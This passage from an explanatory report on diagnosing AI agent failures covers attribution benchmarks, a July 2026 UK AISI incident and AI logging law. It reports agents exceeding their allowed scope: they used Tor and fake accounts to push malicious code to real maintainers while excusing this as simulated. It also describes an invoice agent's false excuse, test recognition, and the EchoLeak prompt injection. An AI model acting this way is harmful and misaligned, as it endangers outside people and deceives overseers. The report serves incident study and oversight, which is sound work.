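| 2 | Reader | Copies the amounts from the invoices, but writes €1,300 instead of €1,800 |
| 3 | Calculator | Adds the three amounts it received and gets €4,600 |
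| 4 | Checker | Approves the total |
| 5 | Payer | Sends €4,600 |
| 6 | Mail agent | Receives a complaint that €500 is missing |
| 7 | Mail agent | Tells the supplier that bank charges explain the difference |

The decisive step in this run is the misreading of the amount at step 2, although the failure comes to light at step 6 and the most obviously false message in the log is the excuse at step 7. In Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs that researchers often use to test attribution methods, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have rescued the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule. Step 2 fits this definition because, with the right amount there, the company would have paid the full €5,100.

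Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min {t : every possible continuation after step t ends in failure}

Under this rule, a mistake isn't decisive if a later component has the job of catching it. If the planner told the checker to compare every amount with the original invoices, the decisive step is step 4, when the checker approved the total, because the run could have recovered until then. If the planner told it only to check the addition, the checker did its job and the decisive step is the misreading.

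This rule is hard to apply literally because agents don't do the same thing every time. If someone reran the task ten times from step 3, the checker might catch the error in seven of the runs. Even after the payment, the mail agent could have reread the invoices and had the missing €500 sent. In practice, a person has to judge which later steps should have corrected the mistake.

The two rules can lead to different repairs. An engineer who blames step 2 will work on the reader, while one who blames step 4 will work on the checker, which could also catch other misreadings. The choice of rule also affects benchmark scores, since a method that always picks the original misreading would get this run right under the Who&When rule and wrong under the other.

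The checker outputs only one word of approval. An investigator can't tell from this whether the checker skipped the comparison, never received the invoices or was never told to compare anything. The investigator needs to see the checker's input to find out.

### How much complete records help

Chen and colleagues measured the value of such inputs with TraceElephant, a benchmark they released in April 2026. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems: 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; 91 from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under an orchestrator; and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. A program placed between each system and its language model saved every request and response, including the instructions, earlier messages and tool results that each component received.

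Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and step in each run. The researchers then gave the runs to an AI agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could look up individual steps before identifying what was at fault. They also gave it the correct answer to the task, or told it whether the repaired software had passed its tests.

| What the method could use | Right component | Right step |
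|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

Adding the inputs alone raises step accuracy by 6 percentage points, and adding the description alone raises it by 2, but adding both raises it by 13. A likely reason is that a component's input is more informative to someone who knows what it was supposed to do with that input, as with the checker and its invoices.

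The faulty component is easier to find than the faulty step because there are fewer components than steps. The two team systems called a language model 20 to 29 times per run on average, and one agent may have made half of those calls. Knowing the component may be enough to send the problem to the right engineer, who still has to find the faulty step.

Replay raised step accuracy only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. That is about seven runs out of 220, which could be due to chance. The method proposed up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. It reran the task up to a suspect step, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and tracked the next three steps. Chen and colleagues kept this window short because random variation builds up in longer reruns, and because many failures came from flaws in a system's design that one correction would not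 fix. The replays therefore tested whether a correction improved the next few steps, but not whether it would have made the whole run succeed, which is what an investigator most wants to know.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. Among Magentic-One's failures, the method found the right step in 8% of the early ones, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. A badly divided task can look sensible until a later step that depends on it fails, whereas a late mistake often comes with an error message or a contradiction. An engineer who trusts such a tool will therefore tend to look too close to the end of the run.

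Human experts also found it hard to pick the step. Chen and colleagues measured agreement among the three people with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures agreement between the experts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. It was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. If every mismatch counts equally, 0.64 means that two experts chose different steps in roughly a third of cases, since random choices from a long run would rarely match. The experts settled their differences by discussion, and the benchmark counts only the agreed step as correct, so some of the method's "wrong" answers may be steps that an expert had chosen at first.

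Older results need even more caution because Who&When contains agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of its 184 runs (about 39), developers can't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone, so even an excellent method is unreliable on those runs. When the researchers reran the original system to restore the inputs of one such run, most of the ambiguity disappeared.

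### Results from autumn 2026

Newer models do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent models directly which step had failed in runs from Who&When. On short runs, which average 9 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best, with 52% correct. On long runs, which average 29 steps, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 39%. The scores on long runs differ by multiples of 3.57 percentage points, which suggests that the test included only 28 long runs. If so, 39% means 11 correct answers.

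A better method can help as much as a better model. When Liao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a whole run and asked for the decisive step, it was right in 16% of short runs and 5% of long ones. Their own method, using the same model, reached 50% and 33%. It traces the final error back through the steps that supplied the information, looks separately for agents repeating themselves, and picks up to four candidate steps. The model then judges from the log, without rerunning anything, whether correcting each candidate would have made the run succeed.

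Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, report one of the highest scores so far, 52.7% on all 184 runs of Who&When. Their method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious results through the map in both directions. In one run, an agent had to count the films that two box-office rankings had in common. A web-browsing agent retrieved one ranking at step 12, an assistant compared it with the other at step 16, and the system gave the answer five at step 19. The correct answer was six. *Demon Slayer* was tenth in the retrieved table, but the assistant had listed the next film in its top ten instead. The method therefore selected step 16 as the source of the error, because the assistant had the correct information at that step and misused it. If the retrieved table had been wrong, step 12 would have been the better choice.

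On 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, the same method found an accepted step in 80.3% of cases. Much of this improvement comes from the change of benchmark. With the same language model, simply giving the model the whole run and asking for the faulty step scored 18% on Who&When and 70% on Who&When Pro. The runs in Who&When Pro contain deliberately inserted errors, so the correct answers are known in advance, but these errors may stand out more than natural ones.

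Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, address the tendency to blame steps that come too late, which they call downstream contamination. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes a browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the following steps on failed attempts to recover. Those attempts look worse than the click. The researchers therefore give every step a suspicion score, then pass some of the suspicion back:

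adjusted score = own score + γ × average score of the later steps that rely on it

The average gives more weight to steps that rely heavily on the step being scored, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the invoice example, the misreading might score 0.4 and the false excuse 0.7. If γ is 0.5 and only the excuse relies on the misreading, the misreading's score rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, which is higher than the excuse's. Natural failures are still hard to attribute, even in systems with complete records. Without knowing the right answers to the tasks, the method found the decisive step in 36% of Captain-Agent's failures in TraceElephant and 23% of Magentic-One's.

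These studies measure accuracy, and a rough calculation can turn it into time. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to work through a failed run and five minutes to check a step that a tool suggests. If the tool is right with probability p, the expected time is

5 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

This gives 55 minutes at 17% accuracy, 47 at 30%, 33 at 53% and 17 at 80%. On these invented times, complete records save 8 minutes per failure compared with outputs alone, and better methods could save much more. But the calculation assumes that the engineer recognises a wrong suggestion. A plausible wrong suggestion can lead the engineer to repair the wrong component, which wastes far more than five minutes.

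Deng and colleagues offer some evidence that automatic diagnoses are good enough to act on. They fed their method's diagnoses into a system that writes advice for agents based on past runs. Agents given this advice scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher on new tasks than agents given the system's usual advice.

### Reading the activations of the model that investigates

A language model that reads a failed run may contain more information about the failure than it gives in its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's activations into a score. They recorded the activations at the end of each step, trained a probe on runs in which they knew the faulty step, and used it to pick the highest-scoring step in new runs. With the small model Qwen 7B, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best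 prompting method.

The researchers describe this as a gap between what the model knows and what it says. But the probe learned from labelled runs and the model did not, so the probe may instead have picked up which kinds of steps the experts behind Who&When tend to blame. The researchers also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that focus on the faulty step and the parts that write the answer, which raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30.2%. This supports their explanation, although they needed labelled runs to choose those parts too.

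An investigator would gain little from the probe alone, since GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better on short runs when the researchers just asked it. The probe reads the activations of the model that investigates the failure, not those of the agent that failed, so it works even on runs by agents whose developers keep their models secret. But it can only help locate the faulty step, and can't explain from the agent's internals why the agent took it.

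### The UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

These benchmarks use runs already known to have failed. On the morning of 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to find the failures first. Their security monitoring had detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the team in charge of the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

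The agents were supposed to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. One agent had gone beyond the simulation and tried to deceive real people into accepting its code. A project maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

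Over the following hours and days, AISI searched all 122 runs of the challenge with automated scans of the transcripts and close reading by experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so up to three days passed before anyone noticed. AISI had complete transcripts during that time but no system that checked them while the agents were running. General network monitoring raised the alert, and only because an agent had used Tor. If it had used an ordinary connection, the behaviour might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI has since begun introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

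The runs also affected one another, because one agent left public messages, accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. An investigator who read only a later run could miss the decisive step if it happened in a different run. This influence also makes the models harder to compare. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but nine runs that may have influenced one another are weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

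After the incident, AISI looked for similar behaviour in about 40,000 older transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic had done a similar search in July, covering about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth incident, which dated from January.

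Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take a person more than 900 years. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. The January incident took about seven months to detect, even though the record existed the whole time. Better logging or an account of the model's internal workings would not have shortened this delay, because nobody had looked at the right transcripts.

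### What the replays established

In its August 2026 report, AISI listed several conditions that had contributed to the behaviour. The task was hard, the agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them to leave outside people alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also gave the agent the false impression that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits. The misconfigured prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed, but it may have made the behaviour more frequent.

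AISI found mixed evidence in the transcripts about whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. An agent's statement that everyone was part of the simulation might express the belief behind its actions or might just be an excuse, since a model's written reasoning is an unreliable account of what drives it.

AISI's researchers therefore rebuilt the test as a simulation and reran it with variations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Mythos 5 again often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

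The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions is the most informative result about the cause, because it suggests that the attacks were not simply due to a mistaken belief that nobody real was involved. But a direct question about harm may lead a model to consider something it overlooks while working on a task, so its answer may not match what it assumed during the attack. The targets in the replays were also simulated, so a model that noticed this while working would have been right. A replay with real targets would remove this doubt, but nobody could responsibly run one.

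XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have had better training, or they may have recognised more often that they were being tested. Only better training would mean that the fault had been fixed. Excluding replays in which a model mentions a test would not separate the two explanations, because a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them. Researchers could compare replays that differ only in how artificial they look, but models might detect signs of a test in even the most realistic one.

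Both organisations had reasons to prefer certain explanations, because AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines the transcripts of all nine Mythos 5 runs, appeared on the same day as AISI's results. AISI plans an independent review by METR.

On 4 August, seven days after the alert, AISI published what the agents had done. It published its findings about why on 23 October, 87 days after the alert, and they left important questions open. AISI spent some of that time rebuilding its security and looking through older tests. But it had the transcripts from the first morning, so missing records can explain little of the difference. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what drove the model's choices, which is where an internal account would be most useful.

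Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that when a model misbehaves in a simulation and writes that nothing in it is real, other evaluators should still treat the behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Otherwise, a model's bad excuse could lead investigators to close a case too early.

### What investigators of agent incidents need

A year before the AISI incident, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a framework for such investigations. The framework borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes from the organisation to the individual error. It sorts the causes of an agent incident into three groups, which also fit the AISI case.

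| Group | What it covers | Possible example from the AISI incident |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions, and the software around the model | AISI had switched off the filters against misuse |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The internet was open, and some prompts were misconfigured |
| Cognitive errors | Visible flaws in how the agent notices, understands, decides or acts | The agent gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated |

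Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws in an agent's outputs and behaviour, without assuming the agent has a human-like mind. Several causes usually act together, and each suggests a different remedy. For example, AISI itself can restrict internet access, but only Anthropic can change how it trains its models.

To find out which causes contributed to the failure, investigators need three kinds of evidence. The first is activity logs, which should contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and the code that connects the model to its tools. The second is documentation of the system, such as its exact version, settings and recent changes. For a serious incident, this may need to be supplemented with access to the model itself so that investigators can rerun it. The third is information about the tools the agent used, including their versions,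 permissions and errors, and their state before and after the agent acted. If an agent orders the wrong goods, for instance, investigators should be able to see what was already in the shopping cart.

Ezell and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test whether it speeds up investigations. The results from TraceElephant support one part of the framework, since complete inputs and a description of the system nearly doubled the share of decisive steps that the method found. Logs of the model alone can still miss important facts. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which don't show what the user or the agent agreed to in an earlier session.

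Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to disclose private information, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but the public information is consistent with two explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better labelling of outside text might fix the first problem but not the second. The logs, Copilot's written reasoning and the details of Microsoft's fix would help outsiders judge whether it addressed the right problem.

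Even a developer with all this evidence may not find a definite cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI knew what it had changed, but it could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. To confirm this, it would have had to train and compare versions with different combinations of the changes, and five changes, for example, allow 32 combinations.

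Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a set period and extend it when an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts. In 2025, Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage, which protects privacy but may make a full investigation impossible. Anthropic could examine the January 2026 incident in August only because it still had the transcripts from its tests. If the 30-day limit had applied to them, they would have been deleted about six months before anyone knew to look.

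## Recording duties, evidence rules and what they cost

The records available to investigators of an AI failure depend largely on what the operator chose to keep. Airlines, by contrast, must have flight recorders on their aircraft. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the same for robots and other autonomous systems. Their recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

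Such a recorder sits inside one machine, but many decisions depend on data from several companies. A year later, Singh and colleagues proposed decision provenance, which tracks data as it moves, for example from a mobile app to the app's provider and on to a payment processor. Each company should record when it shared data, with whom, on what legal basis and under what conditions. These records can show who owes an explanation before anyone has examined the model. In the wet-road collision, that could be the radar's manufacturer, the supplier of the network or the car company.

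### Designing a recorder

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed guidelines. It recommends that operators keep the inputs, outputs, model version and settings for each run, along with a time-stamped history of model updates, changes to safety filters and tools, and deployment approvals. To allow replay, operators would also have to record the source of any randomness.

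How much detail to keep depends partly on the space it takes. Suppose the owner of the braking car drives it for 500 hours in six months and it brakes hard 52 times. Its camera produces full-HD video, and the network examines ten images a second. With typical file sizes, the recorder would need roughly this much space:

| What the car keeps | Space for six months |
|---|---|
| Radar readings, network outputs, safety-cage verdicts and brake commands, ten times a second | 3.6 GB |
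| Compressed video of the minute around each hard stop | 3.1 GB |
| Exact images the network received in the five seconds before each hard stop | 16 GB |
| Compressed video of every journey | 1,800 GB |

Everything except the full video fits in about 23 GB, which is cheap to install in a car. The exact images take 16 GB but are worth keeping, because compression alters a picture slightly and the network may not make the same mistake on the altered version.

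A recorder that saves images only after hard braking will miss other faults, such as when the network fails to detect a pedestrian and the driver swerves. It should also save images after swerves and collisions. Engineers also need a random sample of images from ordinary driving to estimate how often the network is wrong when none of these events occurs.

A record must also last long enough for somebody to notice the fault. Suppose faults come to light after three months on average, with the same chance of discovery every day. If the operator keeps records for R months, the share of faults for which they still exist on discovery is

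1 − e^(−R/3)

This gives 28% for one month, 86% for six months and 98% for a year. An operator doesn't have to keep all records for the same length of time. It can keep the history of model versions for the life of the product, because that history is small and contains little personal data, but it might delete the images after a few months unless someone reports a problem.

### Preventing tampering and controlling access

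Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that reveals unauthorised changes. One way is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a completely different code. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters the brake command in entry 500, that entry's hash and all the later ones no longer match. A manufacturer that controls the whole log could recalculate them, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32-byte hashes, so sending one an hour adds up to about 280 kB per car per year. The regulator can later check the log against these hashes without having stored any of the driver's data. But the chain cannot reveal an event that the car never recorded.

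Access to the record should depend on a person's job, and Sidhu and colleagues want the system to log every access. An engineer studying false alarms needs the images but not the owner's name, while an accident investigator may need both. The victims' side in the Key Largo crash went years without data held on Tesla's servers, which is a good reason not to give only the manufacturer access.

### EU logging rules and their postponement

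The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing loan applicants, and AI safety components in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The logging rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for both groups because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

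| Duty | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logs (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor performance after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027, depending on the reading | 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2028, depending on the reading |

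As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet oblige anyone to keep these logs. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and manufacturers may keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. Whether a system needs logs could depend on whether retraining its network counts as a significant change, and a regulator would need a provenance record to settle a dispute over this.

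The last row has two dates because the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, while monitoring and incident reporting are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists both duties as in force since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting. The bank's reading seems more realistic because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so they don't apply yet. The exemption for existing systems also covers the whole Act.

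### What the logs must contain

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the law, gives three purposes for the logs. They must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for these purposes, as the appliedAI Institute points out. The institute suggests, among other things, giving each training run a unique identifier so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model.

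Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for wanted people. The logs must at least show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which inputs led to a match, and who checked the result. If police stop the wrong person, an investigator can run the image through the system again. But the minimum doesn't cover inputs without a match, so when the system misses a wanted person, the image may not have been kept. The omission is defensible because storing every passer-by's face would be a serious intrusion, but it makes misses much harder to investigate than false matches.

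*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The Nairobi clinic, for example, had no record of whether a clinician saw an alert.

Companies must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Six months would often be too short for software that looks for tumours, because a missed tumour may not be discovered until later.

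### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California also has a reporting law, SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models. The table lists its deadlines, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them, alongside those in the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the current text of the EU rule.

| Law | Type of incident | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
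| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU reporting deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to detect one. They apply even if the company has no diagnosis yet, since it can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Most first reports will probably be incomplete, because even Waymo's fairly quick school-bus diagnosis may have taken longer than 15 days.

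After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could conflict with the need to repair a dangerous fault quickly, but saving a copy of the faulty version largely removes the conflict, because engineers can update the products in use while investigators examine the copy.

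For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers will continue to report deaths and injuries under medical-device law, so the new deadlines won't apply to most of the harm these devices cause.

The EU definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's is wider in one respect, because it includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company would probably not have to report a commercial agent under either law for behaving like those in the UK AI Security Institute's test, because the institute found no resulting harm and the agent tried to deceive an outside maintainer, not its developer.

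### Gaps in monitoring and reporting

Many high-risk industries collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Of the 11 AI developers whose public safety frameworks they examined, six explicitly describe monitoring their models' outputs, and about half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly cover "downstream attribution", or tracing outputs beyond the developer's own service. The companies may do more than they publish, but the gap is at the kind of boundary where Singh and colleagues expected tracing to stop.

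The European Commission's draft report form has fields for an incident's start, detection and end dates, but the end date is ambiguous. It could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that defines the end as the system's return to normal functioning. Their form also lets people mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which could help with the missing event dates that are common in American medical-device reports.

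Their form would let researchers measure the time to detect across many incidents. But it has no field for the date on which someone established the cause, so researchers could not separate the time to diagnose from the time to a verified fix. Recording that date would let them test whether incidents involving opaque models take longer to diagnose, and not only whether they last longer.

### Cars, aircraft and machinery

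Article 12 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to record events such as the system switching on or off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. Investigators can use these records to tell whether the driver or the software was in control. The regulation does not require the car to store what its software detected on the road, information that investigators needed to explain the Uber crash in Tempe.

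In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to record the data needed to explain an AI system's behaviour after a flight, including its interaction with the people using it. The agency distinguishes between recording for routine safety monitoring and recording for accident investigation. The distinction is useful because monitoring may need only a few numbers from every flight, while an investigator needs every detail of one.

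The regulation of July 2026 requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including logging, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. For machinery, the Commission must adopt rules that also cover log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Those rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Who pays when nobody can prove the cause

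Liability law can give manufacturers a financial reason to keep records even where no law requires them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

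Proving a defect or a causal link could be nearly impossible with an opaque system, so the directive makes it easier. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The directive's preamble gives the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

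Suppose the braking car went on sale in 2027, and the injured driver of the van behind it is suing the manufacturer. Dashcam footage shows the car braking hard when the road ahead was empty.

| Evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The car stored the image and the false detection | The van driver can prove the defect |
| The manufacturer has the records but ignores a disclosure order | The court presumes a defect |
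| The car stored nothing | The court may find a defect likely and presume it, and the manufacturer has little evidence to rebut this |
| A pedal record shows that the car's driver braked | The manufacturer defeats the claim |

If the car stored nothing, the van driver could not prove what the network did. Previously the driver would therefore have borne the cost of its decision, but under the new directive the manufacturer may have to.

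This makes a recorder worth buying only if courts presume a defect often enough when records are missing. Suppose the manufacturer faces 50 such claims a year for €100,000 each, and in 20 of them the car's driver braked. With good records, it defeats those 20 claims and pays €3 million for the rest. Without records, it pays €5 million if courts presume a defect in every case, so recording saves €2 million a year. But if courts presume a defect in only 20 of the 50 cases, a manufacturer without records pays €2 million, which is €1 million less than it would pay with them. In this example, recording saves money only if courts apply the presumption in more than 30 of the 50 cases.

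A legal duty to log makes it riskier not to keep records. A court also presumes a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the directive's preamble, this includes products that can't log the information the law requires. But the AI Act's logging rules start to apply a year or more after the directive, so until then claimants generally can't rely on them for this presumption.

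Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but they must usually sue within ten years of the product going on sale. A manufacturer that deletes its logs after six months may therefore lack the evidence to defend itself.

Manufacturers may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. But if testers could have found the false alarms by showing the network enough wet roads, the defect was discoverable, even if the network was too opaque for anyone to explain it.

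### Privacy and trade secrets

Detailed logs can reveal where people drive, what illnesses they have and what they ask a chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names is not enough, because attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining details. They recommend collecting only what is necessary to detect and document incidents. But nobody knows in advance which detail will explain the next failure, so collecting less will sometimes delay finding the cause.

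An operator can reduce the conflict by storing personal content separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete an image on schedule without breaking the chain. If the content is easy to guess, such as a number plate, the operator should add a long random number to it before hashing and delete that number along with the content. Otherwise, someone could hash every possible plate until one matched.

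Consent can also help, as when users send Anthropic their failed conversations as feedback, but a pedestrian filmed by a passing car has no chance to consent. Blurring faces would protect pedestrians, but the altered images might not reproduce the fault on replay. For cameras in public places, the best remaining protection is to delete images quickly when nothing has gone wrong.

Companies also worry that logs will reveal trade secrets to competitors. Investigators and courts can often examine records without publishing them, and the Product Liability Directive allows courts to protect confidential information during disclosure. The EU's AI Office will supervise some systems itself, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group and those embedded in very large online platforms. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose daily penalties on companies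 that refuse, and the rules protect business secrets in its files. Confidential access addresses most of this concern, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the conclusions, as with NHTSA's figures on Waymo.

### Too many alerts

Suppose an AI service handles a million conversations a day, ten of which involve a real incident. A filter catches nine of these and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts a day, more than 99% of them false. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 84 hours of staff time a day.

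Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies deal with this by checking conversations in layers. Fast filters examine conversations as they happen, slower and more careful classifiers check whatever the filters flag, and other monitors periodically review the stored logs. If the second layer passes 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 29 remain, which take less than two and a half hours to read. However, the second layer also discards about one real incident every two days that the first filter had caught. Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend that automatic rules never suppress severe alerts or new types of anomaly.

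Alert overload is a reason to design monitors carefully, but it doesn't justify recording less, because nobody has to read most log entries unless something goes wrong.

### Logs that show what happened but not why

Even a perfect recorder can't show why a network mistook a reflection for a pedestrian. Many repairs don't require that explanation. Anthropic's engineers, for example, fixed six faults in the systems around Claude without reading the model's weights. When the fault is in what a model has learned, a good record at least lets investigators study the model's internals later.

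A recorder doesn't have to store a model's internal activations, because anyone with the same text and the same model can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences, and examine them with methods that did not exist when the failure occurred. In a language model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, the main activations for each token consist of 80 layers of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 MB, while the token's text takes about four bytes. Storing the activations would therefore take more than 300,000 times as much space.

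Investigators can study a past decision this way only if somebody has kept the version of the model that made it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, and one copy is enough to study every decision that version made. A hospital or bank that uses a model over the internet usually can't make its own copy, so it would need a contract that obliges the provider to keep old versions for as long as the logs are kept.
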